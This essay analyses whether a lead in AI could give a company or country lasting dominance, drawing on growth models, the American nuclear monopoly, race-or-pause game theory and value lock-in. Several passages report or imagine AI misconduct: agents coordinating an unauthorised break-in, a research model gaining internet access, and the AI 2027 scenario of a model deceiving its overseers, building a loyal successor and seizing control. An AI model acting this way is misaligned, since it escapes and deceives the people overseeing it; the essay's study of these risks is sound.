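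These results make it less likely that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of only a few months. A nine-month lead would end long before the leader's energy production had doubled. Even at the later pace of one doubling every 1.2 years, energy production would grow by only about 54 per cent in nine months. Binder also holds technology fixed, which makes growth exponential. Two fully automated economies that reinvested the same share of output would then grow at the same rate, whatever their sizes. Davidson's argument therefore depends on technology continuing to improve, and improving faster in the larger economy.

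Binder's figures also suggest that a country could outgrow a rival by reinvesting more of its output, even without better AI. If two automated economies start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. In Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discussed why this kind of competition makes it hard for any country to settle for slow growth. The winner might be the country most willing to hold down its citizens' consumption, which isn't necessarily the one with the best models.

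### One company against the world

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research first and then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality, but would own few of the factories and machines needed to turn ideas into goods.

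Productive physical capital in the rest of the world is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The leading company would have to build machines that build more machines, and overtake everyone else before a competitor matched its AI. Davidson generously supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months of its lead left. Whether that is enough time depends almost entirely on how fast its capital doubles.

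| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 9 months | $2 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

The company would outgrow the rest of the world in time only if it doubled every month. Davidson initially expected physical capital to take about a year to double when AI could first do all human work, so he thought the company would probably fail to do this. At that rate, it would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's economy didn't grow.

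He later revised this part of the argument, and now thinks the relevant doubling time is the one just after AI has finished improving its own software, when the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He had assumed that whoever built more machines would learn more about making them, which favours the rest of the world, but smarter AI might learn more from each machine.

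In a discussion of the essay, Davidson sketched a case he considered more plausible. The company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles in about a month at first and then faster. It would need between ten and eleven doublings to reach $400 trillion within those six months, or one every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, but less confidently than before. Kokotajlo, who was more optimistic about the technology, thought there was a more than 5 per cent but less than 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent.

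A company's one advantage over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But it would be building an industrial base larger than its own government's on land that the government controls, so the government would have strong reason to step in well before the ninth doubling.

### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate this much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year around both 2030 and 2050, close to its recent rate.

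The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Even if it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent around 2050, and the median AI expert 5.3 per cent. The economists were much less certain about growth in this scenario, with about a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 per cent in their combined forecasts.

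The experts most often explained their forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

The large advances in AI since the survey came out in March 2026 need not change economists' minds. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline.

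One reason for such caution is that production depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) call weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, both done by people. In a simple version of their model, machines that did an unlimited amount of one task would only double output. Moving all the workers to the other task would then raise output to four times its original level, but it would stop there until someone found a way to speed up that second task.

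Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the history of American automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth rises slowly, to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Growth accelerates for decades in both cases, and any explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

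Other economic models give much earlier dates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, this takes less than six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption in most such models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a million extra AI researchers might help less than the models predict.

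Much of the disagreement is about whether automation will be complete. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the economic theory and found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Binder goes further and says that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. That is too strong for the near term, since in his own model energy production takes about four years to double once everything is automated. Demand may also matter. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle complains that almost all studies of AI and growth look at how much more it could help people produce, and few address what the extra production would be for.

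If the economists are right, outgrowing the rest of the world would take far longer than any plausible lead in AI. If the United States grew at 5 per cent a year and everyone else at 2.5 per cent, it would need about 46 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. Coyle reports three scenarios from Anthropic, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent. Even with the United States growing at the highest of these rates and the rest of the world at the lowest, it would need about nine years, and other countries would have to copy almost nothing from it in that time.

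### Countries that adopt late

Gaps between countries could widen even if no leader tried to widen them. Income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, considers whether AI will separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It treats the answer as uncertain, but describes American dominance in AI as a goal to be reached partly by exporting the technology. These exports could earn the United States money and influence, but would also spread the technology that Davidson's leader would have to keep at home.

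Poor countries may adopt AI late even if nobody withholds it. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi who earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay more to borrow, and many lack reliable electricity.

In a 2026 model of delayed adoption, rich economies and China take 15 years to automate and end up growing at 18 per cent a year, while the rest of the developing world follows ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in the later adopters is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The 18 per cent growth rate is an assumption about full automation that few of the surveyed economists would accept, and the ten-year delay is a guess based on earlier technologies.

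The same arithmetic gives a leader much less of an advantage over its closest rival. At 18 per cent growth, a country six months behind has an economy only about 8 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be. Delayed adoption could leave Mali far behind the United States, but Mali could not stop an American bid for dominance anyway. China could, and it already installs more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined. In another podcast episode, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson discussed whether a country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

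### What economic size would buy

In an exchange with Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy raised nuclear deterrence as an obstacle, since it protects North Korea from the United States, whose economy is a thousand times larger. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology and might eventually be able to disarm its rivals.

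The same podcast episode gives a rule of thumb that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology. The figure makes sense if both countries are on the same path and output doubles about every 30 years, as it has recently. But the United States has eight times Britain's output and is not 90 years ahead, as the rule would imply. Its economy is larger mainly because it has more people, and the two countries share most of their technology. Economic size would bring military dominance only if the leader had also stopped its technology from spreading.

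Rivals would also see the leader building mines, power stations and robot factories, and might have years to respond with embargoes, sabotage or an industrial programme of their own. Even if they only waited, they might catch up once the leader's growth reached physical limits, unless the leader had used its lead to claim something they could not copy, such as most of the solar system's energy and materials.

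## Why a holder might refrain, and whether restraint lasts

A project with a decisive lead might also hold back, and it can do so in several ways. It can do nothing with its advantage and let others catch up, or use the advantage once for a limited end, such as shutting down dangerous AI projects elsewhere. It can use its lead to slow down and check that its own systems are safe, or share the technology until it no longer has a lead. It can also give someone else the power to stop it.

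Rivals can verify some forms of restraint more easily than others. They will notice if the holder gives them its technology, but they would find it hard to tell a holder that has renounced domination from one that is still preparing for it.

### Bostrom on human and artificial holders

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it to create a singleton. One is that people tend to value each further gain less than the last. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. An agent that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it at 11 per cent.

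People also accept moral limits, or stop when they have enough. They are often unsure what a seizure of power would lead to, and successful revolutions have often disappointed the people who started them. Conspirators also have to fear one another, because a majority that excludes everyone else may then split again, as Davidson argued about economic coalitions.

The last reason for restraint is the death and destruction that conquest would cause. A war of conquest with atomic bombs would have been appalling even when only one country had them. But Bostrom expects conquest to become less destructive as the lead grows, which would weaken this reason. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted to do so.

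Bostrom thinks these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI less, because it might value resources without limit, foresee the results of a takeover more clearly, and have no fellow conspirators to fear. This depends on the kind of AI. Developers can train models to respect limits, though nobody knows whether those limits would hold if a model had a real opportunity to take over. A system made up of thousands of copies might also have internal disagreements, although OpenAI's 1,200 agents managed to coordinate an unauthorised break-in. A human holder with obedient AI would need fewer accomplices than earlier rulers did, so internal disagreement would restrain that person less.

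### What the American nuclear monopoly could do

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. The United States did not use the monopoly to dominate the world, but it probably could not have done so for most of that time.

The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Before one could be dropped, a team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble it. In 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

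In May 1949, a military committee reported on the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight. The attacks might even have united the population behind the government. A participant in Grace's reading group made the similar point that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

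The war plan that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that December was just as pessimistic. It assumed that bombing would not stop a Soviet offensive and that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, then fight their way back as they had in 1944. The American military, at least, did not think the bomb alone could win a world war.

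### Proposals to attack first

Some people nevertheless wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended changing the definition of aggression so that the United States could strike a country preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs passed the report to the White House and said the decision was political. Outside the government, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for threatening or launching a first strike.

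Gentile found that preventive war never became official policy, partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the Secretary of the Navy publicly proposed "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". When the head of the Air War College also publicly recommended preventive war that year, the Air Force's chief of staff dismissed him. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. Gentile thinks Truman was attributing later ideas about deterrence to the 1940s, when military planners were mainly thinking about how to win.

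The monopoly also gave Truman less influence than he might have hoped for. He made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, and the B-29 bombers he sent to Europe as a signal during the Berlin crisis of July 1948 were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Holloway writes that Stalin responded to the monopoly by becoming more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any compromise would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

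### The Baruch Plan and Soviet espionage

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the system was working.

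Stalin could expect the Western countries and their allies to outvote him. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, Moscow also suspected that the plan would obstruct its nuclear programme at first and give the Americans a way to keep their bombs later. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before the two sides agreed on how to inspect each other. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed.

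By then the Soviet Union was already racing to build its own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The US government had also published a long account of the project in August 1945.

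In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The delay would have mattered greatly because it would have prolonged the American monopoly while the arsenal grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to about 440 in 1951 and 840 in 1952.

American intelligence also overestimated how long the nuclear monopoly would last. The first Soviet test came twenty months after the Soviet government's own target date, but several years before the CIA thought it probable. A government that expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to act now, so some of what looks like American restraint may have come from a mistaken belief that there was more time.

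### Whether the United States refrained

Until at least 1948, the United States had too few bombs and aircraft to dominate the Soviet Union, even if its leaders had wanted to. This was partly by choice, since the United States had demobilised most of its forces and was expanding its arsenal slowly. Bostrom's route from the nuclear monopoly to a singleton begins instead with an all-out effort to build more bombs. American restraint therefore consisted largely of not building, during the monopoly, the forces needed to exploit it.

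The years just after the American nuclear monopoly ended are a better test of whether the United States would have used that power. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union had acquired enough plutonium for its second and third bombs only in the last two months of 1949. The American advantage was therefore greater in 1950 than at almost any time during the monopoly.

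In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that interest in preventive war was widespread in the American government until about 1954. The title refers to officials' fear that their nuclear superiority would soon run out. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses his later book on the subject. Richard Betts notes that Trachtenberg thought such motives were rare until his own research changed his mind. Robert Jervis is more doubtful about finding a consistent strategy in the documents, because leaders often improvise under pressure.

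The Korean War, which began in June 1950, gave the United States a strong reason to use the bomb. Officials studied the idea several times and found few good targets in Korea. Attacking bases or cities in China might have widened the war, and America's allies strongly opposed any use. Truman never seriously considered using the bomb. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, did consider it and complained in 1953 about the taboo on atomic weapons, but he didn't use them either.

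Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important military threshold, and gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example. Yet the United States let the Soviet Union acquire them. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubted that a favourable military balance is enough to make a state attack. States do sometimes attack for this reason, though. German leaders wanted war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from becoming stronger.

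The American case offers only limited reassurance about AI because we do not know what Truman or Eisenhower would have done with Bostrom's button. Both faced a strong enemy army, reluctant allies and the prospect of killing millions of people for an uncertain result.

### Using the lead once

A holder could use its lead for one limited purpose and then stop. Israel, the only nuclear power in the Middle East, bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but did not try to conquer either country. Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme that ended only after the Gulf War of 1991. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor.

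Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued that the first group able to build a powerful AI safely may have to use it for what he calls a pivotal act, which would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a system that destroys the world's AI chips, though he says this is an illustration and not his actual plan. A pivotal act is attractive because people would have to trust the AI with only one narrow task, whereas an AI that governed the world would need to understand what people want in almost every situation.

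The researcher Andrew Critch objected that a company known to be planning such an act would frighten its competitors and governments, which would then be less willing to cooperate on safety. The holder may also be unable to stop after one act. If the chip factories survived, they could replace the chips within a few years, and even if the factories were destroyed, engineers would still know how to build new ones. The holder would have to keep watching for new projects and stay strong enough to stop them, which would make it a singleton, though one that enforced only a few rules.

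In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described a milder version, which he calls Plan B. The United States would slightly slow its own AI development while holding China back through strict export controls or, at the extreme, sabotage and missile strikes. Unlike a pivotal act, this would only buy time. It would also give China a strong reason to retaliate, even if the United States meant to use the time for safety.

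### Spending the lead on safety

The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, which differ in how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its lead of about two months over a Chinese competitor. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model is pursuing its own goals, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps the model running with a few quick fixes. The model designs a successor loyal to it instead of to the company. The successor earns people's trust, gains control of much of the economy and the armed forces, and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

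In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the model and brings in outside researchers. They find proof that the model has been deceiving them, shut it down, return to an older one, and then build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American competitors, which keeps the company ahead of China despite the delay. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI in the world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not present this ending as a recommendation.

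The slowdown works partly because the researchers solve the safety problem within months. If they needed two years, a two-month lead would not be enough, even with the extra compute.

How much time a leader gains by slowing down depends on how much it slows and how quickly its rival advances. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after twelve months, during which the leader makes six months of progress. A leader that stops completely has only as long as the rival takes to catch up, which may be more or less than six months, as Gan's example showed. If the leader needs two years of checking, neither policy alone gives it enough time.

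Kokotajlo's Plan C would use a few months of the American lead over China in this way. He prefers Plan A, which he and his colleagues set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They publish the research done in the data centres that train new models, so that companies in several countries can reach the frontier. The leader would deliberately give up its chance of a decisive advantage.

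A long delay would also be dangerous, because companies would go on building data centres and could use all that compute to race if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much compute might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast. If compute grew a hundredfold during the agreement, research that would have taken a year at the start might take about five weeks after the collapse. Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy the new data centres if either side withdraws.

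### What AI developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that this might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and there is no public sign that it has ever decided that one did. The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it does not commit OpenAI to anything if it has the lead.

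In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised a delay under the new policy if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

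This condition is sensible in principle, because a leader can slow down without immediately losing its place. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition is met. When two companies are almost level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in June 2026, each could honestly believe that only the other could wait without falling behind.

Companies have stopped work for shorter periods. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with stricter containment. The pause shows that a leading developer will interrupt its most important work after a specific failure. But OpenAI probably gave up little of its lead, because the pause lasted only eleven days and Anthropic had taken at least six weeks to match each of OpenAI's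 recent leading models.

Companies could avoid falling behind if they all slowed down together, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to limit output may be illegal. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to avoid the detailed discussions that a joint slowdown would need.

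A government could order every company to slow down, even if the companies had no agreement among themselves. Kokotajlo said that about a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition asking for the government to have this power and to coordinate its use with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the idea. A company that supports such a law accepts limits on itself provided its competitors face them too. But an American law would not slow Chinese developers.

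### Why an early promise may not hold

It is easy to promise restraint before the window opens because there is nothing to give up yet. Delaney pointed out that nobody can force the holder to keep that promise once the window is open.

Fearon analyses this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states may fight even though both would prefer a peaceful deal, because one expects to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise to keep the deal afterwards.

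Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting, so fighting is worth 30 to each. In a year one of them will have a decisive advantage in AI. That state promises to take only 60 then and leave its rival 40. Both would do better under this deal than by fighting today. But in a year the stronger state could take all 100. If the rival expects that, the promise is worth nothing to it, and it does better by attacking now, which is worth 30.

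The leader may be sincere, but its rival cannot check what the leader will want in a year. The leader could solve this problem by handing over something now that the rival could still use later, such as chips or a veto over the leader's data centres. Such offers are rare because they give up part of the lead. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the international control system was working, and the Soviet Union would not rely on an American promise for that long.

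The person who makes the promise may also be replaced. Truman did not want to use the bomb again, but he could not decide for Eisenhower, who was more willing to consider it. A lead that lasted ten years would span at least two American presidential elections. Company leadership can change much faster. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to restrain the company, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. This shows that a board's formal power may have little effect when staff and investors oppose its use, although the dispute was not openly about slowing down.

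Even strong restraint can fail if enough holders face the same choice. If each holder had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be only about 35 per cent. Those holders could be different organisations, because a leader that stops may hand its lead to the next project. Anthropic made this argument when it withdrew its pledge. The argument is reasonable, but every leading developer, including the least careful, can make it.

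### When both sides would rather hold back

Game theorists have studied when restraint would serve a state's own interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In their model, a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to cut corners.

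*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to two states that each choose whether to race to develop superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. A state that wins after pausing is certain to keep control.

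A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely to the other state is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Losing control is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. The last variable, σ, is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed almost decides the race.

If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

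C ≥ W/(1−s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a state which wins by racing keeps control, and B is (1−s)/σ. The rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is q. If the rival races, the condition for pausing is stricter:

C ≥ sW/(1−s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

The table applies these conditions to two evenly matched states, so that q is one half.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Each state pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
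|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a race are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone. Which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Pausing becomes easier when the winner gains less, or when neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

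A large lead changes the result. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, with W and σ as in the first row. The leader then prefers to pause once C is above about 1, even if its rival races. But if the leader pauses, the follower can raise its own chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing, and it will do so unless C is above 3.7. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, a case Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This is a serious problem for the hope that a far-ahead leader could make the world safe by slowing down alone.

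Whether a government refrains depends in practice on how it values C. When W is 1 and losing the race counts as 0, a C of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to losing control of AI is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. People who regard human extinction as incomparably worse than foreign domination will find even 8.9 too low. A government that considers defeat almost as bad as extinction has a C close to 0 and will race.

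Roussel and colleagues think concern about losing control of AI is rising, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Public concern may influence a government, but we cannot infer from it how that government would weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of defeat.

The model probably makes pausing look more attractive than it would be in the real world. A state that pauses in the model takes no risk and can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a complete halt. The results also depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9. A government whose experts were confident in their safety work would therefore be harder to persuade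 to pause.

The states also choose only once, and the race ends as soon as one of them builds superintelligence. Real governments could reconsider every year, as their estimates of the risk and of each other changed. A pause that both preferred one year might become unstable the next if one of them made a breakthrough or elected a leader less worried about losing control.

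## Which arrangements would outlast the lead

The leader may make arrangements that rivals cannot reverse even after they catch up. Such an arrangement is permanent only if the leader establishes it before losing the lead and it can then last without that lead.

An arrangement is in place only once it works, which may be long after the holder announces it. If a government bans foreign AI projects in the last month of its lead but needs a year to train inspectors, other countries will be able to turn the inspectors away by the time they arrive. Many arrangements would come too late because they depend on new weapons or industries that take years to build. Others would be ready in time but collapse when the lead ended.

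### What depends on staying ahead

A company can charge far more than its costs only while nobody else sells AI as good, and American competitors have lately matched each leading model within months. The profits may give the company an advantage that outlasts its high prices if it spends them on something its competitors can't easily copy, such as land or chip factories.

It is less clear whether a ban on rival projects would outlast the lead, because nobody can catch up while the ban works. But someone has to keep enforcing it, and that gets harder as technology improves. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary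 offices as well as large data centres. The ban would survive only if its enforcer became ever more intrusive, or if most countries wanted it for their own reasons.

Control of compute should last until rivals have built their own chip industries. That could take most countries decades, but China has already started.

A captured state could last much longer than the lead itself, because a foreign rival that catches up does not restore power to the country's courts and citizens. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without leading the world in any technology. Far more advanced countries have not removed the family from power, partly because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would also have less to fear from his own generals than the Kims do.

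### How AI might preserve a goal for millions of years

Past rulers could not control the future for long, because they died, their heirs wanted other things and their officials disobeyed. Some writers think AI could remove all three limits. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed this idea among the weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history. He called his account of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later made the full case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that such lasting control would be technically possible, not that anyone would attempt it. Their argument depends on six premises.

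1. People can specify a goal in enough detail. It might be a long constitution, and an AI system that understood its authors' views could settle questions the text did not cover.
2. Developers can train an AI system to pursue that goal and not some other one.
3. Digital information can last indefinitely if its keepers store copies in many places and replace any that fail. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion.
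4. The system can learn new things without changing its aims, because a stored copy of the original can check each later version.
5. The institution has enough force to defeat rebels and keep outsiders away.
6. No natural disaster or other shock destroys it.

If all six hold, an institution run by AI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. An AI system might run the country, or only settle disputes while every military and police robot obeyed the constitution. Reloading the original system to interpret the constitution would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

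An arrangement could outlast the lead without a single power dominating the world. A country could entrench a constitution on its own territory, and the constitution would last as long as the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which requires reading a model's aims from its weights, something nobody can yet do reliably.

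AI enforcement could help with the commitment problem that Fearon described. A rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength would be much more credible if its own AI army would refuse orders to break that promise. But the state would have to give up the power to retrain that army before the state became dominant. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would create new opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation, since a government could bind itself to carry out a threat.

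### Effects that survive the regime

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilisation's existence, and predictably make the future better or worse. He prefers this idea to lock-in partly because rulers may remain free to change an arrangement but never do so.

His idea also covers effects that outlive the arrangement that produced them. The conquistadors' technological lead had disappeared long before Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821, three centuries after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but most Mexicans still speak Spanish.

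AI might also make values persist by letting rulers live indefinitely, through medicine or digital copying. MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation, whether human or artificial, to share their views. Such a dictatorship would need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics, and others might feel social pressure to do the same.

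A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure it for the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure it for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling in each decade has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the 5 per cent risk instead applies to each of MacAskill's periods, which start at a decade and double in length each time, the regime has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the regime has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling.

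This makes the deadline easier to meet, because the holder's order can still be unfinished when rivals catch up, as long as it will last long enough to become stronger.

### Where the argument could fail

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. People change their values during their lives, and so do companies, cities and nations, which have no natural lifespan. Computer software does not age either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

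Software degrades mainly because people edit it and because the machines and programs around it change. A stored copy does not change, so the fourth premise partly answers this objection. But a copy that never learns will become a poor judge of a changing world. A stored copy of Madison would need to learn what the internet is before ruling on it, and learning this might change his opinions. An institution therefore has to accept either some drift or growing ignorance.

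New technology has often overturned stable regimes. The Tokugawa shogunate kept Japan at peace and mostly closed to foreigners for more than two centuries, but American warships forced it to open ports in 1854, and it fell in 1868. MacAskill expects such disruptions to end once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. But before then, any arrangement the leader set up would have to survive the fastest technological change in history. A world government could slow research to protect itself, but a single country that did so would risk falling behind its rivals and losing power, as the shogunate did.

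Outside shocks threaten an institution less if it is spread widely. But the calculation for the ten copies assumes that they fail independently, and a world war or a flaw shared by every copy could destroy them all at once. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

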